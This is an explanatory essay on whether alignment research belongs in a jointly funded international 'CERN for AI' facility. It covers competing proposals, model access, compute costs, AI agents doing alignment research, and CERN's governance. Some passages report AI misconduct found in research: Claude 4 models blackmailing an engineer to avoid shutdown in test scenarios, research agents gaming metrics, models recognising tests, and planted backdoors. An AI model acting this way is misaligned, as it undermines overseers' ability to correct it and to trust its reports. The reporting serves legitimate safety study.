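# Should alignment research be done in a jointly funded international facility?

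## What would a jointly funded alignment facility be?

A jointly funded alignment facility is a proposed research institution that several governments would pay for together, where scientists would study how to make the most advanced AI models safe. It would have its own computers and engineers, and some form of access to the leading AI companies' models. Nobody has set one up. Supporters usually compare it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. People now also use the label "CERN for AI" for several other ideas that have little in common with this one.

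Supporters argue that safety research is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, so each company and country has some reason to let the others pay for it, and a shared institution could make up the shortfall. Opponents doubt that research is the main thing lacking. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a mid-2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the main bottleneck is enforcement and political will, and that a research centre with no power over the companies would leave their incentives unchanged.

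### What the facility would study

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. The systems of most concern are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Developers train these models using a program that adjusts a huge list of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its tasks. Nobody sets the weights by hand or can tell what the model will do just by looking at them. Interpretability research tries to explain or predict a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings.

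A thief would also want the weights, since whoever has them can run and alter the model. Companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use the models through an interface that takes in text and returns text. Researchers can learn a fair amount through that interface, for instance by trying to provoke a model into misbehaving, but they need the weights to trace which internal computations produced the misbehaviour. They also need compute, the computing power used to train, run and study models, which is expensive for large models.

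Capabilities are what a model can do, and capabilities research tries to increase them. A facility that wants to study strong models must either train them or get them from others. If it trains them, it is doing capabilities research, even if its founders describe the work differently.

### CERN and the spread of the idea

Twelve European states set up CERN by treaty in 1954 to share particle accelerators. Physicists used its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, to discover the Higgs boson. The Science|Business article *The European Commission is playing with words* includes a list of reasons for CERN's success, drawn up by Cairne, a European confederation of AI laboratories. The treaty gives CERN political legitimacy and funding that lasts for decades. The money is all public, which keeps companies and single governments from directing the work. Each member state sends one scientific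 and one political delegate to the governing body.

The list leaves out who owns the instruments. No company has a bigger collider than CERN's, but companies own nearly all the frontier models, and the compute is in very few countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. A public institution for AI therefore has to borrow frontier models and compute, build rival ones, absorb the owners or do without. People who use the CERN label disagree mostly about which of these it should do.

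Early versions of the idea had nothing to do with safety. In 2017 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with the result as a public good. He made the case in a New York Times essay, reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, and, according to the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, at the AI for Good summit in that city. Marcus argued that university laboratories were too small for the job, because a machine that can really read needs advances in parsing sentences, representing knowledge and inferring what a text leaves unsaid, each a lifetime's work for one laboratory. Corporate laboratories, he said, had the money but spent it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. Half of this diagnosis is now out of date. Marcus cited OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, to show how tiny the open efforts were. By 2025, Abecassis and colleagues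 expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in a single year.

CLAIRE (now Cairne) adopted the phrase "CERN for AI" in 2018, and its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure in Europe. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposes a Multilateral AI Research Institute, with a laboratory on the site of an established university. Safety became a main purpose in 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, described an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN. By that autumn, Wright found it unclear whether the proposals aimed at safety or at capabilities, in *CERN to CERN for AI*, a project for an AI governance course.

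In European politics, the phrase "CERN for AI" became associated with industry again. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large-scale initiative on artificial intelligence* mentions a "CERN for AI in Science" that the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed in March 2024. That July, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen included a "CERN for AI" in her political guidelines, with competitiveness as the goal (Center for Future Generations, 2024). In 2026 a good deal of government interest has gone to oversight. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. These proposals are closer to inspection than to a shared laboratory.

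### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven researchers from universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, examined four kinds of international institution. One would assess risks, one would set standards, one would spread access to the technology, and one, the AI Safety Project, would do technical safety research. They modelled the Project on CERN and on ITER, the fusion reactor that a group of states is building in France. It would need a lot of compute, engineering staff, leading experts in AI and in safety, and access to advanced models, which it would get by agreement with the developers. They do not list training a frontier model of its own.

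Researchers would work to understand models and evaluate their reliability and dangerous capabilities. They would also develop training methods that reduce risky behaviour and procedures for deploying models, including security, monitoring and accident response.

Ho and colleagues expect the project to speed up research through scale, money and coordination. Its international stature could attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. The project would give them the compute, engineers and models they need for experiments, and working in one community would let them hear of each other's results sooner. Ho and colleagues say exceptional leaders would have to direct the research toward the most important questions, but they don't explain how to ensure this. They also don't estimate how large the speed-up would be.

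The proposal gives little detail on governance. The founders would probably be actors already worried about frontier risks, such as the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups. Unlike CERN, the project need not be purely intergovernmental. Membership should become broad in the long run, so that developers around the world recognise and use the research. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone. Members could collectively own other commercially valuable inventions, or license them cheaply, which would give states a reason to join.

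Ho and colleagues name access to models as one of two difficulties. A researcher with deep access could copy the weights, build an imitation from the model's outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to reproduce it. A company would risk its most valuable assets, and a leak could spread a dangerous technology. To address these risks, Ho and colleagues suggest restricted membership, information security, internal review and structured access, which lets outside researchers study a model in depth without receiving a copy of its weights.

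The restrictions limit some kinds of research more than others. Researchers can do evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) through an ordinary interface. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations, requires the weights and architecture, though perhaps not those of the latest model. A company might lend last year's model even if it would never lend its newest one, but this helps only to the extent that findings about older models carry over to newer ones.

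Analysts at Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggest that a neutral institution might broker access to several companies' models and compare their safety in ways that no single laboratory could. They note that the companies' promises of access for outside researchers are voluntary, and they are unsure how much these promises mean without regulation.

Staffing is the other difficulty. Ho and colleagues think that safety research may go best alongside development, where researchers can see how the systems are built and where the developer needs safety expertise anyway. A facility that hired those researchers away could leave the frontier companies less careful. Dual appointments or advisory roles might reduce this problem, but a researcher who works at both a company and the facility could carry secrets to competitors. Restricting membership would reassure the companies, but it would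 give up some of the breadth that was meant to get the findings adopted.

According to the paper, it "remains to be seen" whether the project would be the most effective way to make technical progress on safety. In a summary of what each kind of work could achieve, the authors give safety research a "maybe" for ensuring that AI is safe in development and use, and a "no" for spreading the technology's benefits, harmonising regulation and managing geopolitical risk.

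### Four designs under one label

The Simon Institute, a policy organisation in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the "CERN for AI" label, according to a reply beneath *A CERN for AI is a distraction* that the reply's author drafted with the AI model Claude. According to the same reply, people have used the label for a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an institute that tests models, a way to secure European compute and a joint project to build frontier models. Some people have put their names to more than one kind of proposal. Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage both signed the 2023 paper on the Safety Project. Bengio later co-wrote a plan for a public developer of frontier models, and Brundage sketched a merger of the existing developers.

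It helps to sort the proposals by where the models come from:

- A safety laboratory borrows models from the companies and studies them.
- A public developer trains its own.
- A merger brings all frontier development into one project.
- A network or fund leaves machines and researchers where they are and pools the use of them, or pools money.

Whether a joint facility would speed up alignment research is a question about the safety laboratory. The other designs serve as comparisons.

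The clearest example of a **safety laboratory** is the AI Safety Project, which would own computers, hold models on loan, and publish what it learned about safety. Ho and colleagues leave its governing body mostly undefined. Frazier, a law professor, calls for something similar in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), arguing that research should take priority over regulation while AI is still young, and that an international research body has the best chance of detecting the risks.

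**The public developer.** Two detailed plans exist, and neither is mainly about alignment. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, proposes an institution to pioneer "the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. Its work would fall into four areas: foundational research, scaling promising approaches into cutting-edge systems, applications, and hardware. Foundational research includes interpretability, systems with mathematical guarantees on their outputs, and more dependable reasoning. It would get at least 25% of the spending on compute and staff; the stated reason is that resources might otherwise drift towards quick wins. The other three areas could get up to 75% of that spending.

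CFG's institution would own its compute and the models it trained. Petropoulos and colleagues borrow its structure partly from ARPA, the American defence research agency whose programme directors assemble outside teams with few constraints. Alongside these, in-house teams would handle projects that need tight security or quick exchange. Under the plan, one programme in ten meeting its goal should be enough to justify the whole. Member countries would have ultimate control through a Member Representative Board. Two expert boards, one for the mission and one for scaling and deployment, would check the work and give public feedback. The first members would be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and lower tiers of membership could follow.

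The institution's publication policy would vary with each programme's security needs. It would protect model weights and sensitive algorithms, and earn some income by licensing technology and renting out compute. The budget of €30–35 billion over three years comes from an earlier study, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*. For comparison, Petropoulos and colleagues note that EU rules capped compute investment in a single "AI factory", a public computing site, at €400 million. That would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, at a time when companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. Petropoulos and colleagues also require, as a design goal, that the institution eventually be able to advance the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems.

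Abecassis and colleagues use the term "bridge powers" for countries that have real AI talent and compute but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can rely on American or Chinese models and risk being cut off or given bad terms, or it can limit its use of them and fall behind. They propose that bridge powers pool their compute, talent and data to train frontier models together at a few core sites. Members would contribute money, machines, data or staff in return for access and licences. Member states would oversee the leadership but give it enough autonomy to move fast. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, though the proposal assumes licensing. Members would share research findings with each other. The agreement would also have to protect industrial secrets, which frontier developers rely on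 more than patents, and some alignment results might be impossible to publish without revealing those secrets.

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of a leading training run by starting from about $480 million for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and multiplying by 2.4 a year, which gives $6.6 billion in 2028. They project that the cost of a leading compute cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same years. These are costs per run and per cluster, so a developer that wants to keep up needs a larger annual budget. They pass on a warning from the research group Epoch AI that the underlying method has serious limitations. They also cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive of $5–10 billion for a single run by 2026, several times their own figure for that year. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as having ties outside the United States and China.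 This is weak evidence of who would move, because the count includes anyone who comes from another country, even someone who has worked in California for twenty years.

**The merger.** Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a growing coalition of companies and countries pool their frontier work in one civilian project. The coalition would first develop chips and data centres secure enough to prevent theft of the model weights. Next it would work on safety and agree on a plan for scaling AI well beyond human intelligence. It would then carry out the plan and distribute smaller versions of the resulting models around the world. The argument for a merger is that a project with a large lead can slow down when safety requires it, and that the best safety and security engineers would stop working for rival teams.

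The project would eventually own the leading models and the data centres behind them. Brundage wants outsiders to be able to see its decisions and culture, but he would keep the weights secret and perhaps divide some of the algorithms among teams so that one leaker could not reveal everything. He does not specify the number of members, the legal form or the voting rules, and concedes that the lack of a detailed plan is the biggest obstacle.

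Other proposals would also restrict AI development outside the facility. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes one facility for all frontier training runs, alongside an inspection agency that would let only countries with verified safe practices accumulate large amounts of compute. The MAGIC proposal, in *We can prevent AI disaster*, would place a moratorium on AI above a set amount of computing power everywhere else in the world, and would release breakthroughs only after they are proven safe. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two rivals jointly back a single laboratory.

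Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) consider how such a facility would run in *A Joint International AI Lab*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They ask why states might choose a joint laboratory over a national "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build human-level AI first. For governance and operating rules, they draw on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment sites where scientists handle the deadliest pathogens. They also cover how to keep sensitive research details from leaking and what the laboratory should do if it identified a global security threat. The choice of precedent affects what the laboratory could publish, since CERN shares its results with the world but a containment laboratory has to keep its most dangerous material inside. Another CIGI paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*,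 proposes that states allow very high-risk AI only within such a joint laboratory.

**The network or fund.** Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists as a "CERN for AI". Its partners pool compute, data and talent for particular projects and have no central site. A network like this owns little, and the partners presumably keep most of the control over machines and results. It suits researchers who need computer time, but it is much less useful to those who need the weights of a frontier model, because a company would have to trust every partner that handled them. Networks can also aim to advance AI capabilities. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* describes a 2026 effort in which institutions from Switzerland, India, the United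 Arab Emirates and Singapore are trying to build a competitive model together, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as chief science adviser.

*Building Big Science from the Bottom Up* argues for big science in AI safety, but would start small. It says the field lacks the kind of central infrastructure that CERN gives physicists, and that its work is split among large companies, small organisations and independent researchers. It proposes letting larger structures grow out of these groups before anyone founds a central institution.

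## What slows alignment research, and would a shared facility fix it?

A shared facility would speed up alignment research only if it supplied something researchers are short of, such as models to study, computing power, skilled people, good judgement about what to try, or developers who put the results to use. Researchers inside and outside AI companies are short of different things, and the shortages have shifted since AI models began to do some of the research.

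### Which research needs which kind of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe which techniques each kind of access to a model allows. Their subject is audits, in which outsiders check a model for risks, but alignment researchers use many of the same techniques. With black-box access, a researcher can only send the model queries and read its answers. White-box access adds the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it handles an input, and the gradients, which show how its output would change if those numbers changed slightly. Researchers need activations for mechanistic interpretability, and they use gradients to search for prompts that produce harmful outputs. White-box access also lets them fine-tune the model (train it a little further), which can reveal dangerous abilities that earlier safety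 training had only hidden.

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box testing, in which testers can only query a model, is too weak. A model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures such as backdoors, where the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. They also can't study the model separately from the filters a company puts around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), another paper on auditing, is more favorable to black-box testing because queries are easy to repeat, they work on any system whatever its design, and the results show how the system would behave in practice.

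That last advantage has since weakened. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now recognise more often when they are being tested, so tests before release can miss dangerous abilities. Looking inside the model may help. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced his team's plans. Anthropic's researchers could examine the model's internals, while an outside tester would normally have had only its answers.

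Few of these techniques require a copy of the model. According to Casper and colleagues' list, good enough structured access supports every technique that full white-box access does, so a facility could even do interpretability research this way. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that some of the privacy tools for this still need to become more efficient on large computations.

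Research on training methods needs more than the finished model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), for example, teach a model about its intended character after it has learned from general text but before it is trained to behave well. This requires a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Researchers need a series of checkpoints to see how a behaviour first develops, and they also need the training data to trace the behaviour to the examples that produced it.

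| What the researcher has | What it allows | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Test questions, searches for harmful prompts | Any customer |
| Weights, or remote use of them | Interpretability, gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning | Anyone, for open-weight models; for closed ones, mainly the developer's staff |
| Checkpoints from during training | Trying new training methods, studying how behaviours develop | Mainly the developer's staff, though some open-weight developers publish an early checkpoint |
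| Training data and code | Tracing a behaviour to its source, repeating a training run | Mainly the developer's staff |

Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers for *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* and found that lack of access often held the work back, and that the access needed varied greatly between research areas. Charnock and colleagues found much the same shortage more than two years later. Outside evaluators can still mostly only query the model, sometimes with its written reasoning included, and they get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo gave no formal assessment of the later Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop, according to miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety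 Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such tests.

Companies offer some help. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists free credit of $1,000, sometimes more, for safety researchers who use Anthropic's models, and a fine-tuning service from OpenAI. It also reports that Anthropic gave one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the same access as an employee. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes a May 2026 meeting on access whose participants had no agreed definition of the term.

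Researchers at a facility with standing access agreements could spend months on one model, a clear improvement on the few days that companies now give testers. But the facility would have to negotiate those agreements with the same companies.

Open-weight models reduce the facility's advantage, because anyone can already study a model that was close to the frontier some months ago. Estimates of this lag vary with the measure. In October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber abilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. Public benchmarks may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates it at four to six months where the test questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. These comparisons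 all exclude models that companies are still testing in-house.

A lag of half a year probably does little harm to much interpretability research. But open weights don't help much with questions about one company's training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can reproduce a model's training from the weights without the data and the code.

### People, and AI models that do the research

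Alignment researchers are scarce. In a September 2025 LessWrong post, Stephen McAleese counted the field's organisations and estimated that they had about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers. Technical safety is broader than alignment, so the number of alignment researchers was smaller, though it has probably grown since. A facility with 200 researchers would be small by the standards of big science, but it would need a third as many people as McAleese found in the whole technical field. If it hired them from existing teams, total research might hardly change. Ho and colleagues hope that it would attract scientists from elsewhere.

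AI models may be a quicker way to add labour. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, which makes human researchers the bottleneck. They had nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. This task stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

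Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it closed:

(score of the trained model − score of the weak teacher) ÷ (score with correct labels − score of the weak teacher)

A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would when trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took some 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

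Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the approach on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the facts) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, they chose a small open-weight model with two to seven billion parameters (weights). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted its code to an automated monitor. It then trained the model for about half an hour on a single Nvidia H200 AI chip and shared the result with the other agents.

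Chen and colleagues scored each of the agents' methods by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result on three to five benchmarks. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero overall. They rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model and never saw the benchmark used for the final check.

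The best method beat the untrained model on that final benchmark for all ten faults. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents outperformed them on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human proposals, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

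The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues point out. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Even so, the difference in cost is notable. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human participants $150. The training runs also needed little compute. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, so at half an hour each, training took about 800 hours on one chip, excluding evaluations.

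Neither people nor compute seems to be scarce any more for work on faults that a benchmark can measure, at least on small models. A new facility with a few hundred scientists would add little to this work. It could rent the same AI agents as everyone else, but developers can use their newest models before anyone outside can rent them.

### Do results from small models carry over?

Whether alignment researchers need access to frontier models depends largely on whether methods that work on small models also work on frontier ones. Chen and colleagues reran their best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, with at most about 33 billion parameters, and the improvement held. In separate week-long runs, agents also reduced all ten faults together in open-weight models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

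Wen and colleagues got a weaker result when they tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data that the agents worked with.

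Chen and colleagues got a better result by repeating the search on the larger model itself instead of moving a finished method to it. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some alignment training but not most of it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

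Only people with access to an unfinished frontier model could have run that experiment. It suggests that a facility should ask for more time with finished models and also for checkpoints, which outsiders almost never get. But it is one early study of ten faults that its designers chose in advance.

In interpretability, the evidence for transfer comes mostly from small models. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want the law to require frontier developers to publish a small "analog" of each large model, between 0.5% and 5% of its size. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000. They base the proposal on experiments with steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen or suppress a behaviour.

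In one of these experiments, Oozeer, who also co-wrote the proposal, and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model of half a billion parameters. They found a steering vector that suppressed it and translated the vector for use in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with the same backdoor. The vector reduced the backdoor's success rate in those models from nearly 100% to less than 5%. Lee and colleagues moved steering vectors from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion, where they worked as well as vectors made for that model. Upadhyay and colleagues go well beyond these experiments when they conclude that safety methods transfer reliably to frontier models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026), 350 times as many as the largest model in the steering tests.

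A model's design, as well as its size, can make it hard to study. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares circuits, the groups of internal parts that together carry out a task, in six models. It attributes the differences more to the design of a model's attention mechanism, which lets it draw on earlier words, than to its size. In models with one common design, a circuit was concentrated in one or two parts that researchers could switch off cleanly. In models of similar size with another design, the circuit was spread out and changed with the input.

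Developers could also design models to be easier to interpret. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters have an extra module for this purpose, and all four measures of interpretability improved as training compute grew a thousandfold. This is encouraging for anyone willing to build models this way, but it isn't evidence about the frontier models that a facility would borrow.

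Researchers expect more trouble at scale with ordinary models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) says methods become hard to use above about 70 billion parameters because the parts can combine in far more ways, each part probably stores more overlapping concepts, and each word of output depends on more parts at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls transfer to frontier systems uncertain. Nobody has shown that transfer fails in general, but there is too little evidence for a facility to rely on small models alone.

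### Where compute is short

Compute is a constraint for researchers who want to study the internals of very large models. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would need the memory of about 20 H200 chips just to hold its weights.

Analysis adds much more to the cost. One way to trace a model's internal steps is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's computations using parts that people can interpret more easily. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that this can take thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for a model of 9 billion parameters, and they call it intractable at frontier scale. At about $12 per GPU-hour, the cloud price in Upadhyay and colleagues' estimates, analyzing the 9-billion-parameter model costs tens of thousands of dollars. Kimi K3 is about 300 times larger, so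 the same analysis would cost roughly ten million dollars if the cost rose only in proportion to size. Barez and colleagues say that these methods scale poorly, so the actual cost would probably be higher.

Few outside groups have that kind of money. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety research, expected to spend about $40 million on a call for technical safety proposals, divided among many projects. That July the UK's AI Security Institute started an international alignment fund with £15 million. One frontier-scale analysis could use up a quarter of Open Philanthropy's budget for the call, or about half of the UK fund. A facility with a budget of hundreds of millions could afford several a year, so pooling public money would make the most obvious difference to this kind of work.

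It is less clear whether this would be a good use of the money. Current methods explain only part of what a model does, so researchers may miss a deceptive circuit in the part they haven't examined. Barez and colleagues also report that AI agents auditing models have so far gained little from mechanistic tools compared with simply questioning the model. They advise anyone planning a large investment to first estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere.

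Compute may also become scarce for research on behaviour. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. They expect some harder faults to appear only after an agent has been working for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe a fault and test each fix. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A facility with plenty of compute could run such tests without competing for chips with a company's next product.

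### Knowing what to measure

Extra agents and chips are useful only when someone has a good measure of success. Wen and colleagues think designing these measures is becoming the main bottleneck. Agents can propose and test ideas quickly, but people have to design tests that the agents can't pass by a trick. If a new fault has no test, perhaps because it was too rare in weaker models for anyone to bother with, the agents have nothing to work towards.

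Agents also tend to try the same things. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods against sycophancy trained the model on better answers that it had written itself, and 95% of those against power-seeking used one family of techniques. Wen and colleagues found that agents progressed faster when each started from a different research direction. Chen and colleagues tried something similar with ideas from their human researchers, but it made no difference. This may be because all of their agents had already read the same literature survey, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Judging which research proposals are worth pursuing is harder, for people as well as for models.

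Some alignment questions have no obvious way to score the answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on such questions could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then believe they had made a system safe when they hadn't, even if no AI had tried to deceive them.

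The problem already shows up in small ways. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that a researcher at Arcadia Impact who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of their agents' attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a lucky score. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating.

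A facility could be useful here, and it wouldn't need a huge computer to start. Its staff could build tests, keep some of them secret and check the results of automated research from several companies. A passing result would also be more credible from people with no model to sell. But to find new faults, they would need early access to the models most likely to have them.

### Safety work beside development

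Alignment research reduces risk only when developers use it, and a company's own team has a clear advantage in getting its research used. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in tests using fictional scenarios. The researchers suspected a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools.

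They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each one misbehaved. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the examples closer to the test situations, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader audit.

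In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good behaviour, and found that the benefits of the documents persisted.

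The researchers needed models from before their final training for this work, along with Anthropic's training environments and tests. A shared facility could do something similar if a company lent it all of these, but it would find it harder to get the results to customers as quickly. Anthropic has used the techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, while outsiders could not read the full account until May 2026.

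This supports Ho and colleagues' worry about separating safety researchers from development. They add that the problem might shrink if companies came to treat everyday safety practice and research as separate jobs. A company could then keep the staff who apply safety methods while others developed new ones at the facility. But in Kutasov and colleagues' account, the same team diagnosed the fault, looked for a remedy and helped to change the training.

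In-house research has its own weakness, since a method that works at one company may not work at another. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their results may depend on Anthropic's training systems and base models, and they call for other laboratories to replicate them. Competing companies have little reason to replicate each other's results. A facility that could train checkpoints from several developers could find out which methods work generally, which would be hard for any single company to do.

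In-house alignment teams can also lose resources to product work. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never delivered the promised share.

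Leike moved to Anthropic and co-authored both Kutasov and colleagues' study and Wen and colleagues' study. He struggled for resources at one company and has since published substantial work from another, which suggests that much depends on a company's leadership at the time. Product teams could not take a facility's compute, but the facility would still depend on companies for access to models. A company that failed to give its own staff the resources it had announced might be no more reliable with outsiders. Critics who see enforcement as the real bottleneck would expect this. To prevent it, the facility's founders would need a binding agreement that specifies which models and checkpoints each company must provide, how soon, and for how long.

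## Who would choose the research, and how well do large collaborations choose?

Even if companies agreed to lend their models, a facility would receive more proposals than it could run, so somebody would have to choose among them. Supporters cite CERN as evidence that many governments can choose research well together. CERN's procedure is good, but it relies on features of particle physics that alignment research mostly lacks.

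### How CERN settles its programme

The CERN Council makes the largest decisions. Each of the 25 member states has one vote, however much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though in practice the Council tries to get close to unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. Under the rules of procedure that CERN (2023) adopted, a new programme needs the support of two-thirds of all members, or 17 states, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The budget needs two-thirds of the states that vote. A state that dislikes a programme can sometimes stay out of it instead of blocking it, because CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* lets each member choose which programmes to join, as long as it joins at least one basic programme.

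Governments get a lot of help in judging the physics. The Director-General, who runs the laboratory, prepares the proposals the Council votes on, and a Scientific Policy Committee advises on their merit. The committee elects new members, and the Council then appoints them for their scientific eminence, regardless of nationality, so some come from countries outside CERN.

Every six or seven years, physicists also revise a long-term plan called the European Strategy for Particle Physics. They started work on the latest version in March 2024 and sent in more than 260 written submissions, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026). A working group turned these into recommendations, which the Council adopted in May 2026. The group's first choice for CERN's next big machine is the FCC-ee, which would collide electrons with positrons in a 91-kilometre ring.

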